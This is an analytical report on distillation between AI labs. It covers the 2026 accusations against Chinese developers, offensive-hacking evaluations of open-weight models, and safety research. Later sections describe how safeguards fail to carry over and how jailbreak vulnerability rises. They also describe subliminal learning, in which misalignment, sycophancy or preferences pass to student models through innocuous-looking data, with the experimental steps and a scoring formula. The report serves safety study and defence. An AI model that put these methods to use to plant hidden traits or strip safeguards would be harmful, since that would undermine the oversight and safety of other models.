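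The table is based on the assumption that spending stays constant and everyone gets the same improvements. But leaders have widened the gap by raising their spending much faster than others and by keeping many of their algorithms secret. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

A predecessor, by contrast, narrows the gap between the company and the leader, at least when it serves as a teacher. Suppose that learning from the leader's model makes the company's training ten times as efficient, but only up to the leader's level. When general efficiency is 10, the company reaches 4 instead of 3. When it is 1,000, the company reaches 6 instead of 5. The company then trails by 1 point instead of 2 and reaches level 5 sooner, but it doesn't overtake the leader, and the gap stops shrinking unless the help keeps growing. The steady lag of a few months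 is consistent with this, but it would be equally consistent with followers getting no help and improving as fast as the leaders, so we can't tell from the lag how much predecessors contribute.

Leaders also use earlier models. Google distils its small Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner mentions, and any leader can use an old model to select data for a new one. Followers have no access to some sources of improvement. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, identifies reinforcement learning on live user feedback as an area where closed laboratories could pull clearly ahead. Buying a model's answers doesn't give a follower access to feedback from the provider's other customers.

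### A start-up, a state-backed laboratory and a malicious group

A start-up with eight GPUs can get most of what it needs. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. The start-up can fine-tune such a model, with help from a rented teacher model, to gain a narrow ability such as school mathematics or a particular programming language. It depends heavily on earlier models for this, but it doesn't need secret access to any of them. It can't retrain the leading open-weight models in full, let alone pretrain a rival to them. Pilz and colleagues expect companies in this position to specialise, because the leaders' general models improve too.

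Chinese developers are roughly in the position of a state-backed laboratory that has plenty of money and skilled staff but too few chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A foreign API gives such a laboratory good answers generated on the provider's chips, so the laboratory can save its own chips for training, a point that CNAS also makes.

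Such a laboratory could even skip pretraining by downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro. At 16 bytes of memory per parameter, retraining the whole model would take at least 600 H100s, which is impossible for the start-up but modest for a state. The laboratory would begin about three months behind the public frontier and would not need to deceive an American provider.

Scarce chips also haven't kept Chinese models far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train and that OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 11 times as much, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. The original GPT-4 used more than three times as much compute as K2.5 and scored 22 points lower. Efficiency has clearly improved a great deal, but these totals don't show how much of the improvement came from earlier models. Interconnects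 credits the later Kimi K3 to steady work on data, algorithms, architecture and tools. It is easy to establish that a laboratory like Moonshot had access to earlier models, but how much later it would have succeeded without them is disputed.

The cost of training hardly matters to a small malicious group, because such a group can often run an open-weight model as it is. Any safeguards that came with the model are weak protection once the group has the weights. In AISI's tests, attempting a 32-step simulated attack with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for the closed model whose performance it matched. GLM-5.2 stalled partway through the attack, which was on a network with no active defenders. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test a few months later, in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for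 Firefox that were public but hadn't yet reached users. It produced working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

A group without frontier resources needs only one capable developer to publish its model's weights. Cheaper training still affects the group indirectly, because the more companies can afford to train a strong model, the more likely one of them will release it. The released model's absolute capability then matters, not its distance from the frontier. A model that can already break into a poorly defended company remains dangerous when a closed model gets better.

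The lag gives defenders time to use stronger models, for example to find and fix software flaws before an open-weight model can exploit them. According to AISI's measurements, that time is a few months for hacking. Pilz and colleagues warn that stronger models may not help defenders as much in biology, where even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design.

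## How much of the followers' progress distillation explains

The steady lag between open and closed models doesn't show how far followers depend on the leaders. More direct evidence came in 2026, when American companies and the US government published counts of how often Chinese developers had queried American models, and for what purpose. The counts leave little doubt that the practice is widespread, but it is much harder to work out from them how much it improved the followers' models.

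### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on competition with China. According to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take its models' abilities. Google reported the same day that it had found a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at collecting its model's reasoning traces, but did not say who was behind it.

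Eleven days later, Anthropic named three. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had made nearly 29 million more since April, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much higher totals:

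| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai, also called Zhipu | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no total |

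The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Some of that growth may come from better detection, since Anthropic had earlier in the year improved its tools for spotting distillation.

The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it at length. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and another Chinese developer, StepFun, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models. The agencies apparently inferred this from the amount of querying. According to CyberScoop's summary, the "sheer scale" of the campaigns indicates that distillation is a critical part of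 China's industrial policy on AI.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. API fees alone would add little, since 10 billion tokens at $10 per million would cost $100,000, less than 2% of the figure. The figure is badly misleading only if V3's cost should also include a share of what the American models cost to train, and any such share would be set by accounting convention.

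According to SecureWorld, the agencies describe a campaign that fed the training of V3 and R1, but they list Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among its targets. Those three models came out after R1, so they can have contributed only to later DeepSeek models or to updates of V3 and R1.

The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for controls on chip exports to China. In its February article, it argued that the followers' advances "depend in significant part" on American models and so shouldn't count as evidence that the controls have failed. The advisory was part of a wider government campaign against distillation. SecureWorld points out that the agencies offered no direct evidence for their statement that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

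The Chinese government has an equally clear interest in denying dependence. Its foreign ministry told reporters that Chinese AI comes from "technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, but also defended distillation as a common practice that American companies use too, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. In July, Beijing had itself accused US AI firms of training models on Chinese examples, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

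### What Chinese documents show

Reuters looked for evidence that didn't come from the accusers, reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

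In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They used a smaller OpenAI model to translate them, which gave 10,750 training examples in two languages, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appeals to developers short of chips because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then train on it as often as they like.

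In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described a larger system in which GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote training material in languages other than Chinese. The researchers refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems and trained a small model to organise such teams.

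These documents are good evidence of the practice because the people doing it wrote them. But they mostly describe research projects and smaller models, and companies publish much less about the data behind their best models. The documents also don't reveal a state order to copy American models. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, without telling companies whose models to use. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

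### More than copied answers

A count of exchanges covers several kinds of help. CNAS lists four: writing synthetic data, revealing reasoning traces, cleaning data the developer already has, and grading the new model's attempts. The last two put few or none of the American model's words into the training data, but they were a large part of what Anthropic saw. In its February article, Anthropic described DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers against written criteria. In September, it attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days to Z.ai and concluded that most were for cleaning data Z.ai had already collected. Z.ai also had Claude filter training data, judge other models' outputs, and write tasks with solutions and tests. Xiaomi used Claude to rebuild programming environments from records of old coding sessions.

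Anthropic found that Alibaba's staff also used Claude as any engineer might use a coding assistant, to help with reinforcement learning software and research on model architecture. This wasn't distillation, but such help could speed up a laboratory considerably without leaving any trace in its training data.

### What the token counts show

CNAS tries to judge the importance of the February campaigns from their size. It relies on an estimate by Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 and so has an interest in open models. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and arrived at 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all from MiniMax and Moonshot. CNAS compares this with the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek-R1, which Epoch AI had estimated at 6.4 billion tokens. (The average length that DeepSeek later published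 gives 4.3 billion.)

CNAS states that even a third of the total would be larger than R1's set "by orders of magnitude". A third is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much, so one order of magnitude is nearer the mark. The three companies' shares were also very unequal:

| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens, on Lambert's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
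| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |

For comparison, OpenThoughts 3, a public set of reasoning examples, has about 10 billion tokens, according to RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion, and Lambert thinks a set ten times larger would be quite reasonable. MiniMax therefore collected enough data for a very large fine-tuning stage, and Lambert accepts that this much could "meaningfully improve" a model. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to barely affect its next model, but by Anthropic's later count, DeepSeek made 80 times as many in two weeks of July.

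CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't invest so much in distillation unless it was worth the money. That is probably right, but the investment may have been small. At $10 per million tokens, 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million to $4 million. A company that spends far more on chips might buy the data for a modest improvement, or to find out whether it helps.

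Large counts can also include many tokens that are never used for training. Applying Lambert's assumption to the September figures gives 1.9 to 4.7 trillion tokens. Even the low end is around a hundred times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, so very little of the total can have become fine-tuning data. Cleaning uses up many tokens to produce a few good ones. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period, and Anthropic could establish only that Moonshot kept "at least a portion" for training.

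Hu and colleagues' large gain from only 920 of R1's answers suggests that the benefit also doesn't grow in proportion to the data. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation brought "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures for the gain. If a small part of the data brings most of the benefit, the effect could be large with 150,000 exchanges or small with 150 million.

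### The main reason or one factor

In the Reuters article, a US official familiar with July talks between the two governments said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters names none of these three sources, and people on both sides have reason to prefer their own version.

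It isn't clear that the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively attributes this fairly steady gap to a difference in computing power that hasn't changed much either. It may therefore be more useful to ask why the followers haven't fallen further behind.

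Lambert doesn't consider distillation a crucial factor. Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating the new model's own answers, which no other model can do for it. In a later article, *How distillation is used today*, he writes that distillation helps mainly at an earlier stage, the fine-tuning that gives a model its first reasoning habits. A long process of generating more data, filtering it and running reinforcement learning follows, and it accounts for a growing share of the final performance. He also finds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so followers may not need the newest American model.

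*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, goes further. The author expects that losing access to American models would not greatly harm Chinese developers, because DeepSeek has already shown that a large base model can learn to reason without examples from a teacher model. Chinese companies could also pay experts to write out solutions, as American companies do. The author thinks they use models instead because it is cheaper and easier.

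That argument gives a different explanation for the small size of China's industry for expert-written data, which CNAS takes as a sign that developers depend on American models. If a model's answers are cheaper, few companies would pay for experts. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also predicts that such an industry would grow as soon as there was demand for it. It predicts that independent laboratories would suffer more than large technology companies, which have plenty of data from their own products. In the terms used earlier, American models would then save resources for most Chinese developers without being necessary.

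The case that distillation plays a small role is weaker if American models also help with reinforcement learning itself. Lambert writes that the hardest part of building a fine-tuning set today is often finding good problems, especially ones with an environment in which the model can later practise. Anthropic accuses Z.ai and Xiaomi of using Claude for this kind of work. A model trained this way still generates its own answers, but another model has helped to produce the problems it practises on and the criteria for success. Lambert doubts that using American models to grade answers makes much difference, because graders are unreliable and a top model would cost too much to use throughout a run. The cost objection applies less to using them to write practice problems, because a developer pays for each problem once and can reuse it in many runs.

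Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to settle even a single case. After US officials accused Moonshot of using distillation to build it, Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to the model's technical innovations. In September, the US agencies said more specifically that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected K3. Anthropic's report from the same month offers little support for the agencies' claim. It mentions only one distillation case involving the Fable or Mythos models, an attempt on Fable by Z.ai. Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of Claude models. Moonshot may well have learned from Claude, but the claim about Fable 5 needs better evidence.

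Followers can also learn a great deal from leaders without querying their models. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance and others work out how it was done and reproduce it, with distillation as an additional aid. Epoch AI gives an example from biology. About seven months after the debut of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, a small academic team came fairly close to matching it, despite having only a high-level description of the design and no access to the model. On one measure of accuracy, the team's model scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. A lag of some months can therefore arise without distillation.

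But followers still have to do their own work to reproduce an advance. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would be strange if they could just copy others' results.

Distillation probably helps most when a follower enters a field where it has little to build on. Lambert mentions a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead, and thinks a first set of answers from one of them would be very useful to a follower. In February he said much the same about Claude's skill at long tasks with tools, though he expected other models to offer that skill within months. In such a field, distillation could give a follower its first competent model much sooner, even if reinforcement learning later accounts for most of the model's performance.

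### Estimates from distilled models

Epoch AI has tried to estimate how far distillation could offset the disadvantage of having a tenth of the leaders' compute. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5 models. Without distillation, those models would have needed several times as much pretraining compute to reach their scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and at least hundreds of times as much to reach their scores on MATH.

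The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH, not far below R1's 97.3%, but it fell far behind R1 on AIME 2024. Judged by MATH alone, it would seem to have nearly caught up. Such a large difference between tests suggests that neither score describes the model as a whole.

For a broader range of abilities, Epoch AI had only rougher comparisons. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Ettinger and colleagues also used other methods to build it, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from larger ones that probably have several times as many parameters. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the small models often do much worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

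From all this, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation saves a follower several times the compute, but not ten times. The roughly elevenfold difference in training compute between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 gives an idea of what that would mean. Savings multiply, so their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale:

- a threefold saving covers log 3 / log 11 = 46% of the gap, and other improvements have to supply a factor of 3.7
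- a fivefold saving covers log 5 / log 11 = 67%, and other improvements have to supply a factor of 2.2

So even if Epoch AI's guess is right, we can't tell from it whether distillation is "the main reason" for the followers' progress or "one factor". The calculation probably also overstates distillation's contribution. It counts the follower's full saving, but leaders also train on the outputs of their own earlier models, so only the difference between the two savings helps the follower catch up. The guess also combines savings in data with savings in parameters, which don't convert straightforwardly into compute.

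### Why the share is hard to measure

Outsiders sometimes look for traces of a teacher in the student's writing. Epoch AI describes a method that compares which words and phrases each model uses unusually often and arranges the models in something like a family tree. In one tree, DeepSeek's models seem to shift from resembling OpenAI's outputs to resembling Gemini's. Chinese models also sometimes give their name as Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's text. Such signs suggest that a model was trained on another's outputs, but a model can pick up a name or a common phrase without learning much else. And if Anthropic is right that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some requests to Claude, an answer from one of their services might have been Claude's, a problem that only tests on the downloaded weights avoid.

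Test scores are also hard to interpret. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce this pattern if coding skills are easier to copy than puzzle-solving skills. But the same pattern could appear without distillation if developers with few chips use them mainly to improve coding because customers pay for it.

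Measuring distillation's contribution directly would require training the same model twice, changing only whether the distilled data is included. According to CNAS, outsiders can't do this because the Chinese developer holds the starting model and the rest of the training data, and the record of what it collected is scattered among several American companies. Two full-size runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic came closest to watching the process when it discovered MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model was released. It could follow the data collection through to the launch, but it had no version of the model trained without Claude's outputs for comparison.

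Even that experiment would answer only part of the question, because a developer that lost access to Claude would replace the missing training data by using an open-weight teacher, paying experts or generating more examples with its own model. The second run would have to include the best substitute the developer could afford, or the result would overstate how much the developer depends on Claude.

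CNAS suggests starting with smaller controlled experiments, which researchers could run on open models. But small students depend on a teacher more than large ones do, so a small experiment could easily overstate how much the companies gain from distillation. The benefit also changes with the task. CNAS points out that a grader for problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve may contribute something quite different from a grader for problems that take 10 million.

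## Misuse safeguards and hidden traits in models trained from other models

Companies with less capable models query other companies' models to train their own in new skills. The safeguards that limit misuse of those skills may not transfer, and the newly trained model can also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach it.

### Refusals and monitoring

The provider of a closed model usually protects it against misuse in two ways. Refusal training changes the model's parameters so that it declines dangerous requests. Monitoring relies on separate classifiers that check prompts and answers, and on staff who can close accounts. Monitoring runs on the provider's servers, so it does not carry over to a student trained on the model's answers. The student learns refusals only if they are in its training data, and a follower collecting solutions to maths and coding problems will have few of them.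 Training on a guarded model's harmless-looking answers can even increase another model's harmful capabilities.

Distilled models tend to refuse less, but they aren't always more harmful. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compares R1's six students with ordinary versions of the same Qwen and Llama models. The students generally refused fewer risky questions and gave fewer responsible answers, but in most of the six pairs they also gave harmful answers less often. The highest rate of harmful answers was 7.6% among the students and 17.8% among the ordinary models. The Qwen students with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave harmful answers more often than their ordinary counterparts. The study compared those two students with Alibaba's Instruct versions, but DeepSeek had built them from the base models, so they may have missed Alibaba's safety training.

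A follower can also try to distil the safeguards, but this can make its model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), three small open-weight models trained on a teacher's safe responses became more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Training only on simple refusals mostly fixed this. Jailbreak success fell by 6.7 points for a Llama model and 1.7 for a Qwen model, though it still rose by 7.0 for a small Gemma model. All three got worse at school maths.

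A student trained from a reasoning model also learns from its reasoning traces. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes data meant to teach safety that included traces in which the teacher never recognised a request as harmful, or gave harmful details while reasoning. Discarding every risky example would have left only 6.6% of the data. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that whether R1's 8-billion-parameter Llama student refused a request depended largely on the first sentence of its reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the decision developed more gradually. Distillation may have taught the student to imitate deliberation without deliberating properly, but the two models differ in many other ways that could explain the result.

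Other attempts have gone better. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a 25.3% gain in safety for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 after training it on another Qwen model's data, although its reasoning got worse. *SafeSteer* (2026) uses on-policy distillation from a teacher so cautious that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but the student became safer without learning to refuse harmless requests. Followers can therefore add their own safeguards if they are willing to do the work.

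Not all developers build effective safeguards. In the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, NIST reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write working exploits for software flaws or from attacking simulated networks. This is weak evidence about the effects of distillation, because a developer can also neglect safeguards on a model it trained without using another model.

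### The lag on dangerous tasks

A student may also fail to learn the most dangerous skills. In the same assessment, the leading American models, with their external safeguards switched off, took full control of the target software in an average of 20 of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 did so in none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's classifiers may explain the gap. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, the classifiers would have blocked the most advanced hacking requests, leaving those examples out of the training data. The provider's safeguards would then also limit the harm the student could do.

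This fits the results, but so does the simpler explanation that a weaker model fails first on the hardest tasks. Three months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks. If K3 lagged because it lacked Claude's blocked answers, Moonshot quickly made up for them another way.

A model that usually fails can still be dangerous. K3 completed the assessment's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. On a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders, which the simulation didn't allow for. The AI security company Irregular found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that K3 was substantially more reliable in long attacks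 than the open-weight models the company had tested before.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Safeguards can disappear because the training data doesn't contain them. Some traits do the opposite and reach the student through data in which nobody can see them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this *subliminal learning*. Their basic experiment goes like this:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves owls.
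2. Have it continue thousands of short sequences of numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, without mentioning owls.
5. Ask this student for its favourite animal.

The student often says "owl". Cloud and colleagues also passed on misalignment, a tendency towards harmful behaviour. When they asked a language model to identify the trait from the numbers, it did little better than chance, according to Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models*.

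The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student named cats 3% of the time after full fine-tuning, which adjusts all its parameters, and 87% of the time after training with the smallest version of LoRA (rank 1). LoRA is a common method that freezes the model and trains a small add-on for each of its matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million values, while a rank-1 add-on has 8,192.

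Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning was a fragile by-product of LoRA. In their tests, the effect was strongest at medium ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues found that the effect was weaker at low ranks because the same learning rate had been used for every rank, and that full fine-tuning can also pass on the trait but needs orders of magnitude more data. Small teams rely on LoRA to save memory, so they are the most likely to use the method that transfers hidden traits best.

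Nief and colleagues' other main finding is more reassuring. They trained one student with Qwen's standard opening instruction before every example. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with that instruction, but in 12.9% without it. A trait this sensitive to the wording around a question may rarely show in practice.

Cloud and colleagues held that a trait passes from teacher to student only if both start from the same base model. According to one explanation that Feng and colleagues discuss, raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probabilities of certain unrelated tokens, including numbers. A student that learns those numbers then becomes more likely to say "owl", presumably because the same parameters link the two. A different base model would have different links. Feng and colleagues found some transfer between different base models, but it was weak.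 Such transfer is stronger when the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of continuing numbers, but careful readers can often find faint traces of the trait in those answers.

Under this condition, Claude is an unlikely source of subliminal traits in Chinese models, because those models don't start from Claude's parameters. A developer that distils several specialists back into their common base model meets the condition exactly. So does a team that fine-tunes a Qwen model on another Qwen model's answers, if both come from the same base.

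### Traits passed on by selecting and grading

A model can also pass on a trait without writing any of the training data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, worked with preference data, in which each prompt p comes with a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected one r⁻. They gave a selector model an instruction s, such as to answer in Spanish, and scored each pair by how much the instruction strengthened the model's preference for r⁺:

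score = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

Researchers kept the highest-scoring pairs and trained a student on them without the instruction. The student answered in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish. The effect also appeared when the student came from a different model family than the selector.

Each example reveals almost nothing about the trait, but small effects add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each example moves the student 0.02 units towards the trait, plus a random amount of about 1 unit in either direction. Over 25,000 examples, the consistent part adds up to 500 units, while the random part mostly cancels, leaving about √25,000 ≈ 158 units. Someone reading the examples one at a time would see only the random variation. In lecture notes on this research, Syla and Li (2026) suggest that such data mainly strengthens tendencies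 the student already had.

The same method works for more worrying traits. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, and training on them made students more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the instruction given to the selecting model. The paper also offers a defence that searches for an instruction describing what the data teaches. The instructions it found reflected the hidden trait.

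These selectors had explicit instructions to favour a trait, which an ordinary data filter doesn't have. Kim, Kim and colleagues came closer to normal practice. They took 8,000 photographs with captions written by people and made eight nearly identical versions of each photograph, with slight changes in cropping, brightness, colour and compression. Models they had trained to prefer owls then picked the version of each photograph that, by the models' own estimate, made the caption most probable. This selects the example with the lowest reference loss, without any instruction about owls. Some student models learned from these picks, and others learned from versions picked by models with no special preference.

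A Qwen3 student asked to choose among eight animals picked owls 39.1% of the time after training on the owl-lovers' selection and 28.6% after training on the neutral one. For three other models, the difference was 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, or two to five answers out of 384, although the probability they gave to "owl" clearly rose. In two of the four models, students also passed the preference to a second generation through captions that didn't mention owls.

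So selecting data can pass on a preference, at least under favourable conditions. The researchers had trained the selectors to name owls every time, and selectors and students started from the same checkpoint. In some selection methods that language-model developers use, the selector and successor also share a starting point. Lin and colleagues, and Thede and colleagues, both used copies of the successor's base model as references. FineWeb-Edu is much further from these conditions, because Llama influenced it only through a small regression and many successors trained on it start from random parameters. The dataset's visible preference for school-like pages probably matters far more than any hidden preference.

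Models that grade another model's outputs can also pass on their preferences. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student model wrote number sequences, and a judge model that favored one animal chose the best and worst of every five sequences. Training the student on these choices made it prefer the judge's animal, and training it on the reversed choices had the opposite effect. The results were clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas.

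In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested the same idea with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. Students with 1 to 2 billion parameters wrote numbers or invented words, and each answer's reward was the probability a biased judge model assigned to it. The judge's preference reached the student in 17 of 48 set-ups. The effects were small, typically changing the relative odds of two animal names by around 7%, and in several set-ups the student's actual choices barely changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. With judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of these tendencies appeared in the students' answers.

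Graders often come from the same model family as the student, as V3 did when it graded responses for R1. But V3 gave only verdicts on whole responses, while the judges in these two experiments gave exact probabilities, which carry much more information.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Anyone who has a model's weights can train its refusals away, whether or not its developer used distillation. An open-weight model is therefore safer if it never learns dangerous material. Earlier models can also help with this by finding that material in the training data.

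Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Filtering whole documents discards a lot of harmless text to remove a few sentences, so they also filtered single tokens, either by leaving medical tokens out of the loss, much as Rho-1 does with unhelpful ones, or by replacing them with a placeholder.

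They measured the damage by estimating how much compute an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well. To match the largest model trained with placeholders, an ordinary model would need only 1/7,000 of the compute used to train that model. By the usual rule that parameters and data should grow in proportion, it would have 1.8 billion / √7,000 ≈ 22 million parameters. Filtering whole documents did less damage, with an ordinary model needing about 1/30 of the compute. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and token filtering lowered biology scores only slightly. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew.

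Rathi and Radford built the filter using a chain of earlier models. They started with a tool that splits the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. Two Claude models described the features and picked out the medical ones. Rathi and Radford then used tokens that strongly activated these features as training examples for a classifier with 224 million parameters, small enough to run on the whole corpus. The method is the same as FineWeb-Edu's, except that the classifier finds text to remove instead of text to keep.

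After refusal training, the models with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary ones. This is surprising, because a model that knows no medicine might be expected to have trouble recognising medical questions, and therefore refusing them. The model trained on filtered documents refused medical and ordinary questions almost equally often.

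Filtering makes the knowledge harder to restore, but a determined group with the right texts could still do it. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical text until the models matched the unfiltered one. The model with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as a model that had learned medicine and then gone through a leading "unlearning" method. It is unclear how well these results would carry over to much larger models.

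*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the text and reinforcement learning tasks used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large commercial model, but kept general coding. On Moonshot's own hacking test, the released model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the cuts. The previous model, K3, had scored 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The filtered model therefore kept 83% of the unfiltered version's gain over K3 (47.7 of 57.2 points).

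That is a far smaller effect than Rathi and Radford's, probably for two reasons. Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, while someone who has never read any medical text can't work out the dose of a drug. K3.1 Pro was also built on K3, so it probably started with K3's hacking ability. Filtering only the later stages of training can't remove what an earlier model has already learned.

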